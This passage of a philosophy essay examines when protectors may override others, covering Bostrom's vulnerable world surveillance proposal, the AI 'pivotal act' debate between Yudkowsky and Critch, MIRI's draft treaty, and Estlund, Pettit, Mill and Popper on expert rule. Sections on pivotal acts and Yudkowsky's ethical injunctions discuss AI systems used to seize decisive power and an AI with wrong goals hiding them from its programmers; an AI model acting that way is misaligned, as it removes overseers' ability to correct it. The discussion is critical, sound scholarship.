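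Persuading half of them to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Suppose we have no idea whether it would take ten willing people to bring civilization down or ten million, and treat each of the six tenfold steps in that range as equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only about 0.3 of a step, because 10 to the power of 0.3 is roughly 2, so it rules out about 5% of the possibilities. Bostrom estimates that it would cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10%.

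That leaves two remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. The second remedy is global governance strong enough to prevent wars between great powers and to deal with any state that won't police its own people. He writes that if one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to refuse to monitor its citizens, including one that refused because its constitution protects privacy.

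Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Newspapers and critics have often reported this as a proposal to put everyone under surveillance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and global governance because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. The policing he has in mind covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and he suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain biology labs.

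He is less cautious about timing. Someone might publish a dangerous recipe and leave the world only days or hours to react, but a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore considers building one early and keeping it on standby, though he admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". This goes further than Locke or Walzer. In their emergencies, other people could see the fire or the German army and judge the danger for themselves. If officials must build the system before anyone knows what the danger is, the public cannot check their claim that it is needed.

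### Antidotes, maps and dangerous governments

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes two main objections. The first is that one technology is often the antidote to another. Surveillance of laboratories might stop a bioterrorist, but cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might also defeat the attack. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, it helps to draw balls faster and several at a time, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or soon after it. Regulators who can't tell dangerous technologies from safe ones may also delay the antidotes.

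This works better for germs than for bombs. Tabarrok suggests explosion-resistant buildings and a very spread-out population as antidotes to nuclear weapons that are easy to make, but neither could be in place quickly. A possible antidote doesn't help people who die before anyone has invented, built and distributed it.

The second objection is harder to answer. Tabarrok points out that nothing has yet met Bostrom's definition of devastation, and that states caused the events that came closest. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government with total surveillance would have rivals to crush and nobody outside to restrain it. If 15% of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would have caused the devastation it existed to prevent. The scenario is speculative, but governments have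 committed mass murder many times and nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom concedes that a captured world government could end political progress for good, so he and Tabarrok disagree mostly about which danger is greater, and neither gives a way to measure that.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković describes his two suggestions as additions to Bostrom's framework. He would like researchers to map the space of possible technologies, so that we know roughly where the black balls are before deciding what powers we need. He says that a car owner whose engine fails doesn't replace every part or monitor them all constantly, but takes the car to a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. The idea is attractive, though a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed.

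He also argues that Bostrom treats the size of the apocalyptic residual as fixed, when oppression may increase it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but if surveillance radicalises even a few people, a system meant to catch the residual will also enlarge it, and a guardian who counts only the plots she stops will overestimate how much safer she has made everyone.

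The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously and doubts that we would see it coming. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and the idea of one would seem absurd until chemists learned enough to start a fire that burned across the whole planet. He also proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such recipes for ruin are extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic, and thinks there are many positions in between. He wants to find ways to make dangerous technology less profitable and protective technology more so, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harms they cause, while keeping most of the benefits of a liberal society. Taxes can change what companies build but would do little to stop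 the few people who want a catastrophe.

### The pivotal act

Bostrom remarks that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else in a dire emergency. Some writers on AI safety have given a similar role to a laboratory. They use *pivotal act* to mean a decisive action by one group that prevents anyone from building catastrophic AI.

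Their argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly whatever human minds can. They expect AGI to kill everyone unless its builders manage to *align* it, which means making it reliably pursue what the builders intend. If one careful group succeeds, that won't protect anyone for long, because other groups will build AGI within months or a few years, and one careless group is enough to cause the catastrophe. So, they argue, the careful group has to use its lead to stop the others.

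Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no gentle version of this would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other project in the world. Using AI to improve public debate, for example, wouldn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. "There are no pivotal weak acts", he wrote, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying the world's AI chips to show how much power was needed, not as a plan. He was also very pessimistic about whether any group could align an AI strong enough to do it.

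If the premises are right, the case looks much like Walzer's supreme emergency, with everyone alive at stake and no time to negotiate. Defenders need to argue only that the group must do this one thing, not that it deserves to rule. But the group would impose its decision on companies, governments and billions of people who never chose it, and a group able to do that could presumably do much more.

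### Critch's reply

A few weeks before *AGI Ruin*, Critch (2022) answered a version of the argument that he'd heard from dozens of people, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets everyone carry on. But he denied that the first laboratory to succeed must therefore shut down the rest by force. Before it has AGI, the laboratory will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. Critch thinks the argument wrongly assumes that technologists have to do everything themselves.

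He also argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own staff will start suspecting colleagues who express doubts. Rival laboratories will hear about the plan from people who change jobs. They will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder to get there first. In his later post he added that the head of such a company would have reason to worry that her own employees might one day override her for the greater good.

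Finally, Critch thinks it matters who acts. He accepts that humanity should have some way to shut down an out-of-control AI, including one built by an irresponsible country, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves. In the later post he proposed *pivotal processes*, in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change, and he admitted that coordinating them would be very hard. Such a process gives more people the chance to notice a mistake and doesn't change the whole world at once.

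A commenter on the first post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter argued that people who favour pivotal acts know about the United Nations but expect it not to act, and that telling them something is the UN's job is no use if they can't make the UN care. The commenter did agree with Critch about the harm done by advocating aggressive acts. Replying to the second post, Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's shared shutdown system and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

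Another defender of pivotal acts, in the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguished between not causing harm and preventing it. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it made sure that no faulty test would hurt anyone, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Extra partners and procedures might likewise make an AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but slow it so much that a careless rival finishes first.

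Much of this dispute depends on whether governments will respond to clear evidence in time. If they will, the argument for a pivotal act fails at premise 4 of the guardian's argument, the claim that waiting would take too long. If they won't, Critch's first reply loses most of its force, but his second does not, because the intention to carry out a pivotal act would be enough to cause distrust and racing. The more pessimistic a group is about institutions, the more willing it will be to alarm them, which may help bring about the failure it predicts. Even if a laboratory is right that governments will fail, it may be wrong that it has aligned its own AI. It would then be using an uncontrolled system to carry out the pivotal act.

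### From one laboratory to a treaty

Yudkowsky and MIRI have since focused their public work on persuading governments. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that any group that builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it. They want an international ban because, on this view, even a careful laboratory could not be relied on to perform the pivotal act.

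MIRI researchers have worked out what this might involve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is likely to go very wrong, because some safety problems may take decades to solve and a race makes it hard to stop for that long. Its list of open questions includes how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable.

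In November 2025 the institute's researchers followed this with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). States that join would not develop superintelligence and would prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how close the danger is, they would also ban work that brings superintelligence materially nearer. The paper compares the draft with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of weapons that already exist, whereas the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence from ever being created.

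This comes much closer to what Critch wanted, since many governments would act together and in the open, and each would have agreed to the limits on itself. But the draft would also restrict countries that never accepted it. Members must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in non-member countries, and only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If a non-member thought the measures against it were unreasonable, it would be in much the same position as Locke's people, with no judge on earth to hear its complaint.

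## The objection that being right does not give a right to rule

A country that refuses to join such a treaty may be wrong about superintelligence and still have a complaint against the members who force it to comply. The council could make the same complaint against the engineer. Suppose she is right that the wall will fail and that the council has misread the seepage, and she wants nothing for herself. Many philosophers think she would still have no right to decide for the valley, because they reject premise 5, that whoever is in her position may override those who object.

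### From expert to boss

Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political judgments are true and others are false.
2. A few people know the truth about them much better than everyone else.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for giving them power.

Democrats have often attacked the first two claims, arguing that nobody can be an expert on what the law should be if there is no truth about it. Estlund thinks this is a weak defence, because it rests the case against expert rule on a philosophical theory that people will always dispute. It would also stop democrats from saying that an unjust law is truly unjust. Socrates, on Estlund's reading, believed that wisdom justifies power and avoided endorsing expert rule only by denying that anyone was wise enough, a defence that would fail if someone wise enough appeared.

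So Estlund attacks the third claim, where he finds the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors have their patients' consent, but most people have never consented to their government, so it is tempting to treat expertise as a substitute for consent.

In a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund asked what principle could give people a right to rule because they are right. One possibility is that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Then we would only need to find out whether Catholicism is true to know whether Catholics may rule everyone else. If Catholics were powerful enough, they could settle the matter by themselves. Replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument. The engineer is in a similar position on the night of the storm, because she both decides whether she is right and has the keys.

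### What every reasonable person could accept

Estlund's own answer is an *acceptability requirement*, under which nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. He leaves "qualified" largely undefined, but it excludes the crazy and the vicious. A Nazi's objection to treating people as equals, for example, doesn't count. A mistaken view can still qualify, though. Estlund says that even if the pope had a direct line to God, it wouldn't follow that a state could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

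He suspects that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would pass this test. Suppose graduates know more than other people about economics. A reasonable person might still worry that people who go to college share some bias that researchers haven't yet thought to look for, just as researchers once overlooked biases of race and sex. That worry would be enough to block the ranking even if it were mistaken.

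Tossing a coin would avoid all such rankings and give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result, since nobody could influence it. Estlund rejects it because we also want decisions to be better than random. He therefore looks for the most accurate procedure that every qualified view could accept, and thinks this is democracy, in which many people reason together. Expert rule might do even better at avoiding wars, famines and epidemics, but Estlund's requirement would still exclude it, as Christopher Jay explains in a discussion of the book.

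A guardian could reply that the farmers *ought* to accept her judgment, so their refusal doesn't count. Estlund accepts part of this reasoning. Suppose I have helped you a great deal lately, I badly need help cleaning my garage, and it would be wrong of you to refuse to work under my direction. Estlund thinks you then have a duty to follow my directions whether you agree or not, and he calls this *normative consent*. But *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) applies the idea to authority, not to coercion or other invasive acts, so I may not force you to help. Similarly, if you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still may not take it. So even if the farmers were wrong to refuse the engineer, their normative consent wouldn't justify flooding their land.

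### Who counts as reasonable?

The economist Bryan Caplan's work on irrational voters had started the 2006 debate. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he replied that "because I know best" answers "what makes you boss?" much better than "because there are more of us" does. He considered the average American's views on economics at least moderately crazy and vicious. He argued that if popularity makes a view reasonable, the defence of democracy is circular, and if it doesn't, many of the public's views may be unreasonable. He asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would stop letting it rule.

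Estlund can avoid the circular reasoning because he disqualifies racist views no matter how popular they are. But he gives Caplan no way to tell whether bad economics is also disqualifying.

Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, finds a further difficulty with the acceptability requirement. The requirement is part of the justification of power, so it must itself be acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified. If it counted only redheads as qualified, many redheads would reject it. The people it counts must recognise each other, and nobody else, as qualified.

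That is hard to arrange. Suppose we number political views from 1 to 10, and people regard any view within three places of their own as reasonable. If views 4 to 7 are the qualified ones, the people who hold them all regard each other's views as reasonable. But people who hold view 4 also think that views 1, 2 and 3 are reasonable and deserve a say, so they will reject a rule that leaves those views out. Estlund replies that accepting the correct standard is part of what makes a view qualified. Lister objects that the standard then passes its own test by definition.

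The requirement restrains a guardian only if someone else decides which objections qualify. If the engineer decides for herself, she can repeat the self-shielding step, disqualify everyone who disagrees and report that there are no qualified objections.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), argues that the requirement doesn't exclude all rule by the wise even when people apply it honestly. In a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi, the Nazis' objections carry no weight, so the requirement can't stop the few decent citizens from ruling the rest. He also turns the worry about hidden bias against equal voting. Graduates may share an undiscovered bias, but the electorate as a whole may have a worse one. If the mere possibility of such bias rules out unequal votes, it also rules out equal ones, and a country has to use one or the other. Estlund could say that equality is the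 default when no ranking meets the requirement, but Lister points out that reasonable people may also disagree about the default.

Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to reject the third claim for a different reason. Experts and voters may not have the same options. An evacuation plan that would save everyone if everyone followed it may save fewer people than a clumsier plan that the town chose for itself and is willing to carry out. Putting the experts in charge would then be worse, even though they know more. How often this happens depends on how much cooperation a plan needs, and some actions, such as opening a dam, need very little.

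Brennan's competence principle says that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people and so needs a justification, just as an expert's power does. Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that a voting exam would fail Estlund's requirement, since reasonable people could object to any exam. But they could also object to any voting age. Some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than many adults, and Brennan considers excluding them a real but minor injustice. He concludes that the exam is a lesser injustice than universal suffrage, because he thinks the exam is like the voting age, while universal suffrage is like enforcing the verdicts of his bad jury, which is much worse.

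The comparison with the voting age makes the exam look slightly fairer than it is. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, whereas an exam could exclude some people for life. Brennan replies that nearly anyone who made the effort could pass, though he admits that a party in power might rig the exam. A guardian can still use the general form of his argument. The engineer could concede that overriding the farmers and the council would wrong them, but say that leaving the town to an incompetent council would be a greater wrong. She would then have to show that the council was incompetent and not just mistaken.

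### Finding the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches much the same conclusion as Estlund without having to say whose objections count. He starts from the idea, close to Raz's, that an expert's orders can bind me because following them makes up for my own poor judgment. Following them can do this only if I am better at recognising the expert than at answering the question myself.

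Suppose I answer some kind of question correctly 60% of the time and the true expert does so 90% of the time. If false experts were always wrong, I would have to pick the true expert more than two-thirds of the time to do better than answering on my own, because two-thirds of 90% is 60%. False experts are sometimes right by luck, which lowers that threshold, but I still need some reliable way of choosing.

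People can often recognize a skill they lack. I can't make shoes, but I can tell whether they fit. Viehoff argues that moral skill is different because I can judge someone's record of moral decisions only by using my own moral judgment. Governments have to balance competing values, and citizens who disagree deeply about those values will pick different people as the best judges. Each citizen might have good reason to defer to someone, but no one person would have the authority over most citizens that a government needs.

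People might instead agree to obey whoever has some obvious mark of authority, such as a title, without asking whether the people who have it are wise. Children often obey their parents in this way. But in politics the mark brings money and admiration, so people who lack wisdom will acquire it. Their subjects won't notice, since they weren't looking for wisdom, and these rulers have little reason to admit that they lack it.

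Viehoff argues against the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert. He allows that voters may prefer competent candidates, and that a constitution may help select them. He admits that his argument depends on moral disagreement, so it would fail in a society whose members could all reliably identify the same moral expert. It also leaves aside whether a state may use force, and the engineer can open the gates without anyone's obedience. But the argument shows that others have least reason to defer to her on how to weigh the farms against the town. The council could check her forecasts against past rainfall and seepage, but it has no comparable way to check that judgment.

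### Kind fathers and kind masters

Estlund and Viehoff ask what could justify a guardian's power. Immanuel Kant objected to what that power does to the people under it, even when the guardian is good. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he imagined a government that treats its people as a father treats young children. They would have to rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because such subjects have no rights, even if the ruler gives them everything they want.

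Kant thought people disagree too much about happiness for it to be the basis of law. He thought a state should secure each person's freedom to pursue happiness in their own way, as long as everyone else can do the same. *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, records that he also called a government despotic when the same person makes the laws and carries them out. An engineer who decides what the valley needs and then carries out that decision herself would be doing something similar.

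Kant was not arguing for democracy as we know it. He denied the vote to women, servants, labourers and barbers, on the grounds that they weren't their own masters. In his view a wig-maker could vote, because he sold a product rather than his labour.

The philosopher Philip Pettit bases a related argument on an older idea of freedom, the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave, who depends on a master's will. A slave is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he likes. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone dominates me if they can interfere at will in my choices, even if they never do. Domination is most serious when the choices are basic, such as where I live, what I say and whom I deal with. If my employer could sack me for talking about politics but lets me talk, I am still speaking by permission.

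In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gave an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that the American colonists hated, but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay, but many still objected because Parliament had kept the power to tax them.

Under Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. A guardian can't pass this test by being kind, because the farmers object to the power she has over them. They still have a complaint even if premise 3 is true and she is as fit to hold that power as anyone could be.

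Someone who cares only about what actually happens to people may ask what the slave of a perfectly reliable master has lost. Pettit answers that there are two worries, the chance that the master will interfere and the fact that he can. Making the master more reliable reduces only the first. The two sides will probably never agree, because anyone who doesn't share the second worry will want to know only how reliable guardians are.

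### Someone always has the last word

A common reply to Pettit's argument, made by Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny, is that if domination requires only that others *could* interfere, then everyone is always dominated. Any large enough group of my neighbours could join forces and overpower me, and no law can make that impossible.

Pettit replies that a person or group with power over me now is different from one that might come to exist. A mob that hasn't formed can't decide anything. He imagines walking into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him up if he told Pettit to leave, the group already dominates Pettit, even if nobody has said a word. If none of them knows this, they may come to dominate him, but they don't yet. This seems a reasonable answer, though a few glances across the room could sometimes be enough to let the customers know they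 have each other's support.

The state is harder to deal with, because it already exists and its rulers know how strong it is. Kant thought that someone must be exempt from coercion, since otherwise he would need a power above him, and that power would need another above it. He accepted that subjects must therefore obey, which left them with a ruler they could not check, even though he also condemned paternalistic government.

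Pettit doesn't accept this. Citizens can't each control the state alone, since they disagree about what it should do. But he thinks they might constrain it together, as long as the arrangement also protects each of them separately. He offers only a sketch, to show that the idea is coherent. In his example, a local council hires lifesavers for a beach, with set plans for situations such as a current carrying a swimmer out to sea or a swimmer getting cramp in deep water. This gives them power for those situations. If they had unlimited power to decide who may swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach.

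Somebody will still have the last word, but it matters how much they can decide and whether anyone can take that power away. A council that voters can remove doesn't have the same kind of power as an engineer who answers to nobody. But joint control by the citizens is not enough for the farmers. There are forty farms and three thousand townspeople, and a town that always outvoted the farmers could be as much their master as the engineer would be. They would need protections that the majority couldn't vote away.

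Kolodny proposes a different way to make power acceptable. He thinks the real wrong is being ranked below another person, and that officials can avoid this by, for example, acting only for impersonal reasons and giving everyone equal influence. Pettit worries that officials could meet these conditions just by choosing to. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that, on Kolodny's view, her problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted his power. On this view, a guardian could also make her own power acceptable by behaving well.

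### When the objectors would drown others

The dam complicates this objection because the people who oppose opening the gates are also deciding for others. Keeping the gates shut may kill people in the town, and Kant held that a person's freedom to live as they like ends where it takes the same freedom from others.

Suppose the farmers had chained the wheel to save their harvest, the wall was certain to fail, and nobody had asked the townspeople. Few would say the engineer needed the farmers' agreement before cutting the chain. Cutting it would probably meet Estlund's requirement, because any reasonable person, including a farmer, could accept a rule that lets people prevent such a failure. Her right to cut it wouldn't come from being an expert, since a passing cyclist who knew the same facts would have the same right.

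The original case differs because the farmers haven't chained anything. Their land is simply where the water would go, so flooding it would harm them in order to save others. Kant's remarks on taxes suggest what a fair rule might look like. He thought a war tax could be just, even if people believed the war was unnecessary, as long as everyone paid their share, but not if it fell on some landowners and exempted others of the same class. A rule that let the valley flood the farms might pass this test if everyone shared the loss, but it would fail if forty families bore all of it.

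Second, a competent engineer denies that the wall will fail, and a public body has considered and decided the question. Estlund forbids vigilantes only where there is an adequate system of justice, and thinks that without one people may sometimes punish wrongdoers themselves. By the same reasoning, the council's vote binds the engineer, even if it was a mistake, as long as the council is an adequate body to decide. The council might not be adequate if the two councillors who own farms on the flats had cast the deciding votes, or if the town had no seats on it.

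But the mistake in this case would kill people. If she has warned everyone and the town won't move, the objection seems to require her to leave the gates shut while the reservoir fills. Estlund says the authority of mistaken decisions must have limits, but doesn't try to locate them. Three thousand deaths might well be beyond them. If so, the objection shows that premise 5 is false as a general rule, because being right isn't enough to justify overriding people. But it leaves room for an exception when the harm to third parties is terrible, and guardians usually believe they are facing such a case.

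### One night or every night

Even if the exception applies, it gives the engineer permission to prevent one disaster, which is much less than a right to decide for the valley. In Viehoff's example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't carry out the treatment himself tells me what to do. I should obey him because I already have a duty to help and following his instructions is the best way to do it, but his authority covers only the treatment. A government claims authority to settle what nearly everyone in its territory should do, all things considered.

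If the engineer has only a permission, the farmers have no duty to help her. They can take her to court afterwards, and she may owe them the price of the harvest even if she was right to flood their fields. The permission ends when the water goes down. If she had a standing right to decide, she could also choose what to do about the next storm, and the farmers would have to comply.

She could turn the permission into something close to that right without claiming it. Suppose she gives the keys back on Thursday but keeps copies in case the council makes the same mistake again. She intends to use them only in a real emergency, and perhaps every use will be justified, but she alone will decide what counts as an emergency. On Pettit's account, she would dominate the farmers even if she never touched the wheel again, and anyone who wanted to plant on the flats would be wise to ask her first.

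## The objection that protectors misjudge their own reliability

An engineer who keeps copies of the keys relies on premises 2 and 3 of the guardian's argument, that she sees the danger better than those who object and that she is fit to hold the power. No one else checks either premise, so her case depends on how well she can judge her own reliability.

### Feeling sure and deciding for others

John Stuart Mill discussed this problem in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which asks whether a government or the public may suppress opinions it thinks are false. He wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He argued that nearly everyone, censors included, admits to being fallible in general, but few people take precautions against it or suspect that a belief they feel very certain of could be one of their errors. In his view, rulers who are used to deference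 trust themselves on almost everything, while other people trust their own party, church or class. It doesn't trouble them that the same causes that made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists in Peking.

Mill then raised an objection to his own argument. Governments have to act on beliefs that may be wrong. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes they should never tax or fight. If officials have thought carefully and honestly believe a doctrine will do great harm, it looks like cowardice to let it spread just because earlier governments persecuted opinions that people now accept.

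Mill answered that we may act on a belief because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed, which is very different from assuming it's true in order to stop them from trying. He thought human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, so anyone who prevents that correction also removes the grounds for trust. He pointed out that even the Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, heard a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint.

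The engineer may still have grounds to trust her own judgment. Mill says that a person who has sought out objections and answered them has "a right to think his judgment better" than that of any person or crowd who hasn't. She could claim this right if she had checked ten years of records for the seasonal pattern her colleague described. But it is only a right to think her judgment better. Mill accepted that people may feel sure, but he objected to their deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side.

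Mill's answer applies to opening the gates, even though that isn't censorship and she might do it after a long public debate. Some acts prevent correction as effectively as a ban on speech. Once the farms are flooded, the council can't undo the decision, and if the wall holds, nobody can prove that it would have held anyway. A decision that others can test and reverse a week later comes much closer to meeting Mill's condition.

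Mill's most striking example of a sincere mistake is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill thought he had better grounds than anyone alive to consider himself the most enlightened man of his time, and describes him as just and tender-hearted, with ethical writings very close to the teachings of Christ. But Marcus believed that reverence for the old gods held a troubled society together and that Christianity would dissolve it, so he authorised the persecution of Christians out of a sense of duty. Mill says that no one should punish dangerous opinions unless he thinks himself wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius. One example doesn't show how often good rulers make such mistakes, but it does show that a guardian's learning and good intentions aren't enough to establish premise 2.

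### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper thought Plato had confused political philosophy by asking who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that this question is hard to answer with anything but "the best" or "the wisest". He objected that such an answer is no use unless we can count on getting such rulers, and he suspected that most rulers had been no better than average, morally or intellectually, and often worse. He asked instead how people can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage.

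He also saw a logical problem with giving anyone the final say, because they may use it to give the final say to someone else. The wisest man may decide that the best man should rule, and the best man may prefer to leave everything to the majority. A majority may vote for a tyrant, as some have. Democrats who believe that the majority is always entitled to rule then cannot consistently oppose him.

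Popper avoided this problem by basing democracy on a decision to resist tyranny, not on a claim that majorities are wise. He called a government a democracy if people can remove it without bloodshed, for example by voting it out, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which means "in most cases, not at all". In his 1987 Der Spiegel article *On the Theory of Democracy*, he wrote that it doesn't matter who rules as long as people can get rid of the government peacefully. A government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content.

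On this view, premise 3 matters much less. A country that can dismiss its rulers doesn't need to know in advance whether they are fit to rule. Popper could reject good guardians as well as bad ones. He preferred a bad policy in a democracy to a wise and benevolent tyranny, as long as people could still work for peaceful change. In the valley, a follower of Popper would obey the council's vote without having to believe it was right, and would campaign to reverse it.

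The engineer will answer that she can't run a campaign before tomorrow night. Popper's preference assumes that people survive a bad policy and can then correct it, but the people who drown in the town can't vote anyone out. But dismissing a guardian afterwards doesn't undo her irreversible mistakes either. When either side could make an irreversible mistake, people need to know beforehand how reliable the guardian is.

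### Corrupted hardware

In 2008, years before he argued for a pivotal act, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect protectors to judge themselves too favourably. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, to take over, and then to be corrupted by power themselves. They don't have to plan this. It would be enough that some of their ancestors had more children by behaving this way.

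Yudkowsky calls a mind like this "corrupted hardware". Seizing power will seem righteous and altruistic to someone with such a mind whether or not it would help anyone else, so the feeling is weak evidence that it would. He therefore proposes the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He words it this strongly because if the rule only banned seizing power when it *seems* beneficial, people could reply that in their case it really is. He still justifies the rule by its consequences, since people who know that their reasoning about power tends to go wrong may do more good by following it than by judging each case on its merits.

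Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) that people who allow for the bias and redo the calculation may still get it wrong, because they make the allowance with the same mind, and that reasoning may be corrupt too. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethical rules always argue for looser rules, never stricter ones. If they were honestly correcting a bias in their own favour, some would presumably end up with stricter rules.

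The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky offers no experiments to support it. Ruthless people may just be better at winning power, in which case power didn't make them ruthless. But the argument still holds without the story if people who feel entitled to take power for the common good are often wrong. Psychologists have tested that more directly in experiments on power and moral certainty.

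Yudkowsky didn't make his rules absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman caught them but let them stay because they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Knut Haukelid, one of the saboteurs, thought about warning the watchman but decided it might endanger the mission, so he just thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against" what the saboteurs did.

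### Humans, machines and the pivotal act

Yudkowsky meant his rule only for humans. He wouldn't give it to a society of AIs whose estimates were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. He compared a well-designed AI being corrupted by power to an AI starting to bleed, because he saw such corruption as a product of human biology.

But *Ethical Injunctions* proposes a similar rule for an AI still under development. If the AI ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers, it should shut itself down without reconsidering, because that conclusion probably means its goals have gone wrong. An AI with the wrong goals has a motive to hide this from people who would correct it, even if it has no human ancestors. So the exemption applies only to an AI that is well calibrated, and someone has to check whether it is. An AI that vouches for its own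 calibration is in the same position as the engineer.

These essays are hard to reconcile with a pivotal act, in which one group would use powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. Humans would have to decide to do it, and saving the world by taking decisive power over it is the kind of plan that people running on corrupted hardware would find attractive. Yudkowsky could say that his rule forbids cheating to seize power, and that a group that only destroyed AI chips wouldn't be ruling anyone. He could also cite the ferry, since he accepted that people may sometimes have to do something terrible to stop a weapon.

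Neither reply fully removes the difficulty. The saboteurs were fighting an army that had occupied their country, while a pivotal act would override companies and governments that had attacked nobody. And destroying the world's AI chips would itself take immense power. The 2008 argument doesn't rule out a pivotal act, but it means a group's belief in its own good intentions should count for very little, so the group would need evidence that outsiders could check.

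### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people can also act too often even when none of them is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who can each take some step alone. All of them want only the common good, and each honestly estimates the step's value. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. If the step is harmful, the people who realise this will do nothing, but the step will still be taken if just one person mistakenly judges it beneficial.

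Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England to hunt, and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. Economists describe a similar pattern at auctions, where the winner often pays too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that none of the other bidders thought the item was worth that much.

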